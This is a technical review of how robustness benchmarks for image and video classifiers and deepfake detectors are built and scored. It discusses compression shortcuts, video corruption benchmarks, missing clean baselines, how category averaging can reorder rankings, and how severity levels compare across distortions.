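*Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tests how compression affects detectors trained on GenImage, a large dataset of JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images. Compressing the generated images made the detectors much more likely to classify them as natural. The detectors may have associated compression with natural images, but compression could also have destroyed traces of generation. The second experiment therefore uses natural photographs stored as uncompressed PNGs, which contain no such traces. The detectors classified 80.4% of these photographs correctly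 without added compression and 100% at JPEG quality 60. This increase is very hard to explain unless the detectors associated compression with natural images.

The size of the problem differs from one test to another, and a tester can estimate it by adding an intermediate step. Save all the images, real and generated, as JPEGs of quality 95, then compress those copies further. The total drop splits into two parts:

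$$M_{\text{original}} - M_{50} = \left(M_{\text{original}} - M_{95}\right) + \left(M_{95} - M_{50}\right)$$

The subscripts 95 and 50 are the JPEG quality of the images in both classes. Suppose a detector scores 95% on the original files, 80% when every image has quality 95, and 70% when every image has quality 50. The ordinary test would show a drop of 25 points, but only 10 come from the heavier compression. The other 15 appear once both classes share a format.

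Those 15 points are an upper estimate of the shortcut's contribution, because light compression can lower a detector's score by itself. XceptionNet lost 23 points at quality 95 on FaceForensics++, where the real and fake test frames both came from uncompressed video, so it had no difference in format to exploit. Compressing only the real images, as in *Fake or JPEG?*, helps to separate the shortcut from the damage done by compression, because a detector that depends on the shortcut should get better at recognising real photographs as their JPEG quality falls.

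Another remedy is to report results separately for real images that had been compressed and those that had not, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does. In the uncompressed group, neither class has JPEG traces, so a detector cannot use them to tell real images from generated ones. This split requires real photographs that have never been saved as JPEGs, which are scarce outside a few curated collections.

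Giving both classes the same format doesn't remove every strange compression result. After Zhou and Wang had saved all their images at quality 95, further compression to quality 50 still raised one detector's AUC on fakes from the BigGAN generator from 0.879 to 0.979. A variant of that detector rose from 0.934 to 0.984, while a different kind of detector hardly changed. They attribute the rise to BigGAN's low-resolution images, which had been enlarged before the test and react unusually to compression. Matching the formats did not change which generators were hard for each detector.

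An unmatched format can also confuse a comparison between two datasets. *Fusion Under Component Failure* tests detectors on the collection whose real and generated images have different JPEG settings, and on a second collection of screenshots. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses every image in the same way, which removes the JPEG difference between the classes. The detectors did worse on the screenshots, but the paper does not conclude that they failed to generalise to new material, because losing the compression cue could have caused the same drop.

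## Single-factor tests on video

A video is a series of still images, called frames, so noise, blur and changes in brightness can degrade it just as they degrade a photograph. Video also has its own distortions, many of which come from the codec, the program that compresses a video for storage and unpacks it for viewing.

Neighbouring frames usually look very similar, so codecs save space by storing an occasional frame in full and describing the frames in between mostly by how they differ from others. If a bit changes during transmission, the decoder rebuilds one frame wrongly and then uses it to rebuild later ones, so the damage spreads until the next complete frame arrives. Losing a packet, one of the small units in which a network sends data, has a similar effect on a larger scale.

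FFmpeg's *H.264 Video Encoding Guide*, part of the documentation for a free video-processing program, explains two common ways to set how much an H.264 codec compresses video. A constant rate factor (CRF) keeps the quality roughly steady and lets the file size vary. It runs from 0, which is lossless, to 51, and raising it by 6 roughly halves the file size. The C23 and C40 versions of FaceForensics++ use CRFs of 23 and 40, so by this rule a C40 file is about a seventh of the size of its C23 version. An average bit rate instead fixes the file size and lets the quality vary, so a busy scene loses more detail than a still one.

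A video can also reach the classifier at an unfamiliar frame rate. If it has half as many frames per second as usual and the classifier still takes 32 consecutive frames, those frames cover twice as much time and every movement looks twice as fast. Unlike with photographs, a tester adding noise to a video must choose between using the same pattern on every frame, like dirt on a lens, and drawing a new pattern for each frame, which makes the noise flicker.

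### Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, adapted the approach of ImageNet-C to classifiers that name the action in a clip, using two large video collections. Kinetics has clips of 6 to 10 seconds showing 400 kinds of human action, and the setting often reveals the action, as a pool does for swimming. SSV2 (Something-Something V2) has clips of 3 to 5 seconds with less background, and a classifier has to follow the movement to tell, say, opening something from closing it. Yi and colleagues picked 200 classes at random from Kinetics and 87 from SSV2, then applied 12 corruptions at five severity levels to the validation clips, producing 60 distorted copies of each set.

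Half of the corruptions are spatial, meaning they depend only on the content of a single frame: shot noise, rain, fog, contrast, brightness and saturation. The other half are temporal and depend on a series of frames: motion blur, frame rate conversion, bit errors, packet loss, and two kinds of H.265 compression, one at an average bit rate and one at a constant rate factor.

The scoring is simpler than for ImageNet-C because it doesn't use a reference network. For each corruption, the score is the average accuracy over the five severity levels. Yi and colleagues also divide the average over all corruptions by the accuracy on clean video, to separate robustness from general performance.

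They tested more than 60 models in all. Their main comparison covers eight, all trained on clean video. Seven are convolutional networks, which build up their output from small local patterns, and TimeSformer is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a clip directly. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Kinetics clean | Kinetics spatial | Kinetics temporal | SSV2 clean | SSV2 spatial | SSV2 temporal |
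|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4 | 52.5 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| I3D | 70.5 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 58.3 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 43.7 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 64.5 | 57.4 | 41.4 | 46.7 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 47.9 | 60.7 | 48.7 | 33.9 | 38.5 |
| X3D-M | 62.6 | 43.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 49.3 |
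| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 68.2 | 74.7 | 60.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |

Every model lost more accuracy under the spatial corruptions than under the temporal ones, but this depends on the corruption strengths Yi and colleagues chose. Comparing one corruption's effect on the two datasets is safer. Frame rate conversion lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.9 points on Kinetics. On SSV2, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 11.9 points for the convolutional networks and by 3.4 points for TimeSformer. The larger drops on SSV2 make sense if its classes depend on how things move.

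Rain hurt TAM less than contrast changes did on Kinetics, but more on SSV2. Under rain, its accuracy fell 19 points on Kinetics and 43 on SSV2, from 61.8% to 19.2%. Under contrast changes, it fell 29 points on Kinetics and only 10 on SSV2. Yi and colleagues suspect that rain destroys more information about movement than contrast changes do, even though they class both as spatial. Their two groups are based on how a corruption arises, which is a poor guide to its effect on a classifier.

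Bit errors and packet loss left some Kinetics frames unrecognisable to people, yet 3D ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 62.2% under bit errors and to 65.9% under packet loss. Fog lowered it to 49.1%. The undamaged frames probably still showed enough of the scene to classify the video.

TimeSformer performed best on the corrupted versions of both collections. On SSV2 it beat TAM under corruption, although TAM was slightly more accurate on clean video. TimeSformer's lead on SSV2 is larger than the published summary suggests, because the paper's overall averages for six of the other models are 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the means of their twelve separate scores. Yi and colleagues credit the transformer design, but size may also have contributed. TimeSformer is 2.6 times the size of the largest convolutional network in the comparison, and they found that robustness increased with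 size among the convolutional networks. They also found a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. SlowFast needs about a quarter of the computation of 3D ResNet-50, and on Kinetics it kept 78.5% of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with 81.1% for 3D ResNet-50.

Training on noisy clips lowered a video classifier's average accuracy over all corruptions by 3.2 points, although noisy training data often makes image classifiers more robust. Yi and colleagues trained 3D ResNet-18 on Kinetics clips with random noise in every frame. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.9% under shot noise, but fell from 40.5% to 28.7% under fog and from 43.0% to 28.2% under contrast changes. Yi and colleagues conjecture that fresh noise in each frame adds false information about movement. Training with one fixed noise pattern per clip could test this.

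They also trained twelve versions of this network on a 40-class subset, each on a single corruption. Nine did worse on average than a version trained on clean clips. In a few cases, training on one fault helped with a related one. Training on bit errors, for example, raised accuracy under packet loss from 72.0% to 75.1%. The relative score, which divides average accuracy under corruption by clean accuracy, can be misleading. The version trained on fog had the best relative score, 100.5%, because it averaged 41.8% under corruption and 41.6% on clean clips. It was still the least accurate version on both, and the version trained on clean clips reached 78.9% clean accuracy.

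### Work since 2021

Later researchers have not settled on one test. *RobustFormer* (Bastola, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) tested its video models on Kinetics-400P, which has five categories of corruption: noise, blur, temporal, digital and camera. It also used corrupted versions of two smaller collections, with five spatial corruptions and one temporal corruption. Scores from these tests are not usefully comparable with scores from Mini Kinetics-C, because the classes, corruptions and groupings all differ.

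Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, describe robustness research on video classifiers as scattered across incompatible implementations, with results that are hard to reproduce. This is partly because a video test involves many choices before any distortion is applied, such as clip length, frame spacing, and the rule for combining several clips into one answer. Changing any of these can alter the reported robustness even when the model stays the same. Their software provides a common procedure for testing 30 video classifiers.

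Its own tests are mainly adversarial, though. An adversarial attack calculates a small change to the pixels to make a particular classifier fail, whereas the distortion from a codec or a dim room isn't designed to cause errors. The published results come from 100 Kinetics clips. UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy, at 86.7%, but fell to 27.0% under attack, while TAdaFormer fell from 80.0% to 40.4%. These results should not stand in for results on ordinary distortions such as packet loss.

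The software could still be used for single-factor tests. Several of its defences against attacks are ordinary operations, including JPEG compression, blur and flips, and it can measure a classifier's accuracy after applying one of them to an unattacked clip. However, the paper's table of defences includes only results under attack.

### Deepfake videos

The companion study by Lu and Ebrahimi tests deepfake detectors under 12 conditions in seven categories of video processing: H.264 compression (C23 and C40), brightness (up and down), contrast, noise (fixed in strength but changing over time), flipping (horizontal and vertical), resolution (reduced by factors of two and four) and filters (greyscale and "vintage"). All the test videos come from FaceForensics++.

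The image experiments also used two of the three detectors, XceptionNet and CapsuleNet. The third is Self-Blended Images (SBIs), a method for making training data. It blends an authentic face with a slightly altered version of itself, which leaves faint traces like those face-swapping programs leave where they join two images. An ordinary image network then learns to tell the blended faces from the untouched ones. Because the training data contains no actual deepfakes, the network cannot simply learn the traces specific to one deepfake program.

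These are the AUC scores in percent for detectors trained on raw or C23 video:

| Condition | CapsuleNet, raw | XceptionNet, raw | SBIs, raw | CapsuleNet, C23 | XceptionNet, C23 | SBIs, C23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light compression (C23) | 77.97 | 69.49 | 90.43 | 95.61 | 98.34 | 91.71 |
| Heavy compression (C40) | 54.14 | 55.70 | 76.27 | 66.03 | 70.71 | 75.43 |
| Brighter | 73.31 | 65.92 | 86.38 | 93.27 | 97.07 | 87.63 |
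| Darker | 70.62 | 66.40 | 86.47 | 92.31 | 96.65 | 86.51 |
| More contrast | 69.31 | 65.32 | 85.94 | 91.55 | 96.34 | 87.40 |
| Noise | 54.14 | 50.50 | 71.52 | 53.50 | 51.04 | 57.06 |
| Horizontal flip | 73.13 | 65.26 | 85.98 | 91.98 | 96.20 | 86.84 |
| Vertical flip | 63.20 | 57.36 | 79.28 | 71.49 | 66.82 | 81.22 |
| Resolution ÷2 | 65.43 | 57.23 | 76.35 | 80.28 | 83.42 | 75.40 |
| Resolution ÷4 | 56.99 | 55.90 | 63.62 | 67.56 | 72.03 | 64.31 |
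| Greyscale | 68.38 | 65.51 | 86.27 | 87.43 | 93.17 | 87.31 |
| Vintage filter | 72.94 | 66.90 | 86.54 | 88.86 | 94.99 | 86.28 |

Training XceptionNet on lightly compressed video takes it from the worst of the three detectors to the best under light compression (98.34) and under all the changes of colour and brightness. Its score still falls to 70.71 under heavy compression and to 51.04, close to guessing, under noise. Training on heavily compressed video instead raises the score under heavy compression to 80.69 but lowers the score under light compression to 83.25.

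SBIs gains almost nothing from compressed training data and loses 14 points under noise. Lu and Ebrahimi infer that it depends more on the difference between a real face and its blended copy than on footage quality.

The vertical flip produces the clearest contrast between the detectors. With C23 training, XceptionNet scores 66.82 on upside-down videos and SBIs scores 81.22. Lu and Ebrahimi think this is because SBIs relies on general, local traces of forgery, which remain when the face is upside down, while the other two detectors rely on inconsistencies across the whole face.

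The horizontal flip is a good comparison because it also rearranges the pixels but leaves the face upright. XceptionNet scores 29.4 points lower on the vertical flip than on the horizontal flip, CapsuleNet 20.5 points lower and SBIs 5.6 points lower, which fits the explanation. The journal version, Lu and Ebrahimi (2024), adds a fourth detector, UIA-ViT, a transformer that looks for inconsistencies within a frame. UIA-ViT loses 14.5 points.

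However, preprocessing could produce a similar pattern, so the scores don't prove the explanation. A separate program finds and crops the faces that XceptionNet and CapsuleNet receive, and such programs often have trouble with upside-down faces. If the cropping went wrong, both detectors would do badly whatever traces they relied on. A tester could rule this out by cropping the faces from upright frames and then flipping the crops.

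### The missing clean baseline

Unlike the table for still images, the video table has no column for the untouched test set, and neither does its counterpart in the journal version. Readers therefore can't calculate the drops in performance or see something odd about the detectors trained on raw video.

CapsuleNet scores 77.97 under light compression alone, 73.31 on brightened videos, 73.13 on mirrored ones and 72.94 with the vintage filter. It is surprising that mirroring lowers the score more than compression does, since a mirrored face is still an ordinary face. The other detectors show the same pattern. Brightening, darkening, extra contrast, mirroring, greyscale and the vintage filter are very different edits, yet SBIs scores between 85.94 and 86.54 on all six, about 4 points below its score for light compression. XceptionNet's scores for the six edits are within 1.7 points of one another,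 also just below its score for light compression.

This pattern would arise if saving each edited video had also compressed it. Software normally has to decode a compressed video's frames before it can brighten or mirror them, and encode the result as a new file. Each edited copy would then have two distortions, the edit and the compression, and the compression would cause most of the harm.

This is an inference, since the paper doesn't give the encoding settings for the edited videos, but other results support it. In the image experiments, where Lu and Ebrahimi edited decoded frames, the raw-trained CapsuleNet scored 99.20 on clean frames and between 96.12 and 99.17 under all but the most extreme gamma correction. Brightening a video should therefore not reduce the detector's score to 73.31, unless the brightening was far stronger.

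Lu and Ebrahimi also retrained the detectors on raw frames with random blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast, but no flips. XceptionNet's score on horizontally flipped videos rose from 65.26 to 92.32, while its score on vertically flipped ones barely changed, from 57.36 to 57.65. CapsuleNet went from 73.13 to 89.40 on the horizontal flip and from 63.20 to 62.61 on the vertical one. Retraining on degraded images apparently removed most of the "horizontal flip" problem without teaching the detectors anything about flipped faces, as one would expect if compression had caused the problem.

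Such an accident can easily happen with FFmpeg, the program Lu and Ebrahimi used to process their videos. Its usual H.264 encoder has a default rate factor of 23, the same as in the light compression condition. A researcher who brightens a video and saves it as H.264 without setting the quality will therefore also apply light compression.

The default setting does not fully explain the lower scores. If the edits were harmless and the videos were otherwise only encoded once at factor 23, the scores should equal those for light compression, but they are 4 points lower. The edited videos may have been compressed twice, although the journal version states that the final tests start from uncompressed data. The encoder may also have had other settings, or each edit may do a little damage of its own. The framework's released code should show which files the editing commands read, and whether they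 specify a codec and a rate factor for the output or leave both to FFmpeg.

If the inference is right, the raw-trained detectors have fewer weaknesses than the table suggests. Their poor scores for brightness, contrast, mirroring and filters would mostly reflect a single weakness to compression, which would also lower the average over the 12 conditions. The comparison between horizontal and vertical flips is more reliable, because both copies would have been processed the same way.

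### A re-encoded control copy

The remedy is one more copy of the test set. The tester decodes every video, makes no edit, and encodes it again with exactly the settings used for the edited copies. The total drop for an edit *k* then splits in two, as it did with the intermediate JPEG copy for still images:

$$M_{\text{clean}} - M_k = \left(M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{control}}\right) + \left(M_{\text{control}} - M_k\right)$$

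The first bracket is the drop caused by re-encoding, and the second is the additional drop caused by the edit. CapsuleNet's scores give a rough idea of the sizes, with its 99.20 on clean frames as the baseline and its 77.97 under light compression as a stand-in for the control. Re-encoding then accounts for 21.2 points of the horizontal flip's 26.1-point drop, and mirroring for at most about 4.8.

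The control copy has the same settings as the edited copies, but compression doesn't always damage them equally. A noisy video contains far more fine detail than a clean one, and the encoder has to discard some of it. For noise, the second bracket therefore includes the codec's effect on the noise. Scores near the 50% floor are also hard to compare. The raw-trained XceptionNet scores only 7.9 points lower on the vertical flip than on the horizontal flip, while the version trained on C23 scores 29.4 points lower, probably because compression had already lowered the raw-trained model's score most of the way to 50%.

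Testers who want to measure only the effect of the edit can avoid lossy compression by passing the edited frames straight to the detector or saving them losslessly. FFmpeg supports lossless H.264, but according to its documentation, the files will probably be huge, and converting the colours from RGB, which most image software uses, to the format video normally uses can itself alter the picture. It is worth running the procedure once with no edit to check that every pixel comes back unchanged. For a platform that re-encodes every upload, compressed copies are closer to real use, so the control copy is the better choice.

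The effect of an extra encoding depends on which details the classifier uses. If the clips in Mini Kinetics-C also went through one, it can't have lowered accuracy much, because the copies with a converted frame rate would have gone through it too, and no model lost more than 1.9 points on those. Recognising a swimmer doesn't require the finest detail in the frame. Deepfake detectors trained on raw video seem to depend on that detail, so an unnoticed encoding step can affect them more than the edit the test is supposed to measure.

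## Grouping results by category of operation

A test with 20 conditions gives 20 scores for every classifier. To make the results easier to compare, testers usually average the scores by category, such as compression, noise or blur. Developers use these averages to see which weakness to work on first. Many testers then average everything again to get a single number for ranking. Both kinds of average depend on which operations the tester groups together, how many conditions each category holds, and whether conditions or categories are weighted equally.

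XceptionNet and CapsuleNet, the deepfake detectors in the image study by Lu and Ebrahimi, show why category averages are useful. These are their average AUC scores in percent after training on all three quality levels of FaceForensics++:

| Category | Conditions | XceptionNet | CapsuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3 | 93.88 | 90.54 |
| Neural compression | 3 | 68.34 | 67.83 |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 56.06 | 75.17 |
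| Blur | 3 | 73.79 | 66.87 |
| Gamma correction | 4 | 84.51 | 82.30 |
| Shrinking | 3 | 76.44 | 67.34 |
| Published overall average | | 75.50 | 75.01 |

XceptionNet does better in five of the six categories, but CapsuleNet leads by 19 points under noise. CapsuleNet is therefore the better choice for grainy night-time pictures, and XceptionNet for shrunken uploads. The overall averages don't show this difference, since they are only half a point apart.

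A category average can also hide differences within the category. CapsuleNet's average of 82.30 for gamma correction comes from three scores between 85 and 94 and a score of 56.02 for one extreme setting.

### Six ways to average the same scores

The published overall average is the mean of the six category averages. It leaves out one of the 20 distorted conditions, Poissonian-Gaussian noise, which simulates the noise in real photographs. CapsuleNet scores 64.87 on that condition and XceptionNet 51.43.

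Including this condition can reverse the ranking. The first row below comes from the paper, and the other rows are new calculations from its published scores.

| Averaging rule | XceptionNet | CapsuleNet |
|---|---|---|
| Six categories weighted equally, Poissonian-Gaussian noise left out (published) | 75.50 | 75.01 |
| The same 19 conditions weighted equally | 75.98 | 75.39 |
| All 20 conditions weighted equally | 74.75 | 74.87 |
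| Six categories, with Poissonian-Gaussian noise in the noise category | 75.31 | 74.58 |
| Seven categories, with Poissonian-Gaussian noise on its own | 72.06 | 73.56 |
| Five categories, with both kinds of compression together and both kinds of noise together | 74.15 | 73.66 |

Without the extra noise condition, the models rank in the same order whether categories or conditions count equally. With it, CapsuleNet leads by 0.12 points if all conditions count equally and by 1.5 if the extra noise forms its own category, but XceptionNet leads by 0.73 if the extra noise joins the noise category. All three results use the same 20 scores.

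This is because noise counts for less when results are grouped by category. The four noise conditions make up a fifth of the average over 20 equally weighted conditions, but noise makes up a sixth of the six-category average, however many conditions it contains. CapsuleNet's lead is smaller on Poissonian-Gaussian noise (13 points) than on Gaussian noise (19 points), so adding the Poissonian-Gaussian condition reduces its lead in the noise category.

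The five-category version follows the paper's description of its framework, which puts JPEG and neural compression in one category and both kinds of noise in another. That description also defines the overall score as an average over every distortion and strength, which would be the third row. All these rules are defensible, so a ranking that depends on which one is used is not very informative.

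The video table in the same framework instead averages its 12 conditions equally. Averaging by its seven categories would lower the score of XceptionNet, trained on lightly compressed video, from 84.73 to 83.15, mainly because noise is the only condition in its category and its weight would rise from a twelfth to a seventh. CapsuleNet would fall from 81.66 to 80.35 and SBIs from 80.59 to 79.40, so the order would stay the same. A detector's overall image and video scores are not comparable, because the two averages are calculated differently.

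An error in a few scores can outweigh a half-point lead. *A Novel Framework for Assessment of Learning-based Detectors in Realistic Conditions* (Lu, Luo and Ebrahimi, 2022) contains an earlier version of the image table, in which CapsuleNet trained on all quality levels has the same neural compression scores as CapsuleNet trained on Celeb-DF. This looks like a copying error, and the later table has much lower scores. The correction alone would lower CapsuleNet's overall average by 4.5 points, about nine times XceptionNet's published lead.

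The two tables also treat scores below 50% differently. Twelve such scores in the 2022 table appear in the later one as 100 minus the original value. For example, CapsuleNet trained on raw frames went from 41.78 to 58.22 under medium blur. The higher figure is what the detector would score if someone reversed its answers, which a user could do only by knowing which distortion each image had been through. Restoring the original values for this detector would lower its overall average from 65.41 to about 62.7 and halve its lead over XceptionNet. With low scores reversed, chance deviations around 50% can only raise an average, when they should partly cancel out.

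A tester who needs one overall score could weight each category's score by how often its operations occur in use. A platform that mostly receives compressed files would give compression most of the weight. Publishing the separate scores lets other users apply their own weights.

### Counting similar distortions more than once

Seven of the 15 scores in ImageNet-C's mean corruption error are for three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. If a network that is robust to one kind of noise is also robust to the other two, the benchmark measures nearly the same ability three times.

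In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of one network on different distortions. The networks sorted photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. For each distortion, the robustness score was the accuracy on distorted images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. A network trained only on clean images scored between 0.79 and 0.87 under three kinds of noise, and training on any one of the three raised all the scores to at least 0.96. Results for blur were similar. The clean-trained network scored between 0.61 and 0.80 under four kinds of blur, and every network trained on one of them scored at least 0.89 on all four.

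This conflicts with the earlier finding, cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich, that training on one type of blur did not protect against others. Five broad animal groups are much easier to tell apart than the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which may explain part of the difference.

In Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, the comparison becomes a formula. Take two distortions, 1 and 2, and three copies of a network. Model $m_1$ trains on clean images and images with distortion 1, model $m_2$ on clean images and images with distortion 2, and the standard model $s$ on clean images only. With $R_c^m$ as the robustness score of model *m* under distortion *c*, the overlapping score is

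$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{s}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction is the gain under distortion 2 from training on distortion 1, divided by the gain from training on distortion 2 itself. The second fraction swaps the two distortions. The score is 1 if training on each distortion works as well against the other as training on that other distortion does, and 0 if neither kind of training helps against the other distortion.

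In the 2019 results, for example, the standard network scored 0.80 under zoom blur, the one trained on zoom blur scored 0.98, and the one trained on defocus blur scored 0.94. Training on defocus blur therefore gave 78% (0.14 / 0.18) of the possible gain. Under defocus blur, the standard network scored 0.61, the one trained on defocus blur scored 0.98, and the one trained on zoom blur scored 0.89, so training on zoom blur gave 76% (0.28 / 0.37) of the possible gain. The overlapping score is about 0.77.

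To estimate the score, a tester makes two distorted training sets and two distorted test sets, trains the three models, and measures each model's accuracy on the clean test set and both distorted ones. The tester then calculates the robustness scores from those accuracies and puts them into the formula. Training takes the most computation. Laugros and colleagues needed thirty models and two weeks on one graphics card to compare all the ImageNet-C corruptions on two network designs. The two designs gave very similar results.

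The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially. All of them damage the texture of an image. Laugros and colleagues then took the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and compared them with the other seven. The table gives Corruption Errors, where lower is better, for a standard ResNet-50 and four networks that other researchers had trained to be robust:

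| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four improved more on the overlapping group. ANT, which trains a network on noise, gained 21 points there and only 5 on the rest. Its average on the whole benchmark is 63.7, better than the 65.5 of AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images. AugMix would rank ahead if the overlapping group counted for less than a third of the total, so their order depends on how many noises and blurs the benchmark contains.

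Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to developers using ImageNet-C as a target. Alternatively, noise and blur may be easier to train against. The standard network also had more room to improve on them, with an error of 81 against 73.

The last two columns show distortions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints over the edge of the image, and "obstruction" covers a random square. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard network on both. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore weak evidence that a network will handle partly covered images well.

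Distortions that overlap in object recognition may not overlap in deepfake detection. In Lu and Ebrahimi's tests, training XceptionNet on compressed frames helped it far more with light blur and shrinking than with noise, so noise seems to belong in its own category for that detector.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), a follow-up paper, used the scores to build the categories themselves. A clustering program sorted 40 distortions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Five have an obvious visual meaning: spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour. The sixth is a mixture. Across 21 networks, the correlation between robustness to one distortion and robustness to another averaged 0.67 when both were in the same category, compared with 0.10 when they were in different categories.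 The number of categories depends on a stopping rule that Laugros and colleagues chose, so another rule or another list of distortions could give a different number.

They then built thousands of small benchmarks and checked how well each predicted the networks' losses on unusual photographs. Benchmarks with six distortions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.695 with losses on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in odd positions and settings. Benchmarks with one distortion from each of the six categories averaged 0.757. The gain was modest but appeared on all five photo collections in the test. Testers who can use only a few distortions should therefore choose them from different categories.

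### Grouping by cause and by visible effect

Training dozens of networks takes too much compute for most testers, so they group distortions by what they already know about them. Their groups often mix causes with appearances. In ImageNet-C, for example, brightness is in a category named for a cause, "weather", while another category is named for an appearance, "blur". Its "digital" category combines effects as different as elastic stretching and JPEG compression.

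Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, propose giving each distortion two labels. The first is the stage at which it arises: the environment, the lens and sensor, the image-processing software (including compression), or the transfer of data between parts of the system. The second is its main visible effect, such as noise, blur or a change of colour. From these labels the researchers, all of them at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, form twelve groups:

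| Main source | Groups |
|---|---|
| Environment | Weather, obstruction |
| Lens and sensor | Noise, blur |
| Processing software | Resolution, compression, colour, brightness, geometry, sharpness and contrast |
| Data transfer | System failures |
| Varies | Changes over time, such as flicker or dropped frames |

In this scheme brightness leaves the weather category, and the four "digital" corruptions go into four different groups.

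The two labels can separate distortions that look alike. A badly focused lens, a moving camera and smoothing software all produce blur. A classifier that withstands one kind may fail on another, because focus blur varies with distance, motion blur has a direction, and software often smooths the whole picture evenly.

The twelve groups barely reflect this distinction. Eleven correspond to the visible effects and one to system failures, and focus and motion blur are both in "blur". Damage from faulty pixel-correction software is in the noise group, although its source label is software. Separating results by cause therefore requires reporting both labels, not just the group. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that mixed cases can be classified in more than one way, and they present their assignments as conventions.

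### Why severity 3 differs between distortions

Even with sensible categories, averaging results relies on the conditions being comparably strong. Most benchmarks number severity levels from 1 to 5, but each level is just a setting of one particular program, such as blur width or JPEG quality. Becker and colleagues measured how these settings change the pixels by comparing each distorted photograph with its original in three ways.

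PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, is based on the mean squared difference (MSE) between the pixel values of the two images. For brightness values from 0 to 255,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means a stronger distortion. A drop of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times larger.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For windows *x* and *y* with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

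$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so that a higher figure means more damage.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by measuring how much a trained neural network's internal responses to them differ. It is 0 for identical images and increases with the difference.

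These are the results for six ImageNet-C corruptions, all at level 3:

| Corruption | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Pixelation | 24.5 | 0.008 | 0.227 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.027 | 0.513 |
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Frost | 9.7 | 0.297 | 0.394 |

The 17 dB gap between JPEG compression and frost corresponds to a roughly 50-fold difference in squared error. Even at level 5, JPEG compression (24.4 dB) is milder by this measure than Gaussian noise at level 1 (22.3 dB). If a classifier loses more accuracy under noise than under compression at the same nominal level, the cause may be that the noise is stronger, rather than that the classifier is especially sensitive to it.

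The measures also rank the distortions differently. Frost is stronger than noise by PSNR but weaker by LPIPS, so no single conversion could put all distortions on one scale. The 1 − SSIM figures look too low for noise this strong, which normally lowers SSIM far more, so the calculation may have a scaling problem.

Two distortions with the same name can differ in strength at the same level. Gaussian blur at level 1 has a PSNR of 27.5 dB in the ImageNet-C version. In a version designed for research on picture quality, level 1 leaves the image unchanged and level 3 has a PSNR of 27.4 dB. Within one distortion, a higher level isn't always stronger. By PSNR, elastic stretching is milder at level 3 (18.7 dB) than at level 2 (12.8 dB).

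Measuring the distortions can also expose faults in the software. In the picture-quality set, five of the 24 distortions show no measured change at any level, and JPEG compression measures about 5 dB, which would make the image almost unrecognisable. These results are more likely to be programming errors than real effects.

The test case for Becker and colleagues was object detection, in which a program finds and labels every object in a photograph. They applied 59 distortions, one at a time and at five levels each, to 5,000 photographs. The ImageNet-C corruptions generally caused larger losses than the picture-quality distortions at the same nominal level, as expected from a set designed to make classifiers fail. It is unknown how far this pattern holds for deepfake detectors, since they may depend on traces too faint to affect any of the three measures much.

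Pixel measurements also can't show how hard an image is to classify. Mirroring a photograph changes almost every pixel and gives a very low PSNR, but a mirrored cat is still easy to recognise. A weaker distortion can also do more harm than a stronger one. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about pictures and found that glass blur did the most harm at its lowest level and the least at its highest, on both of its datasets.

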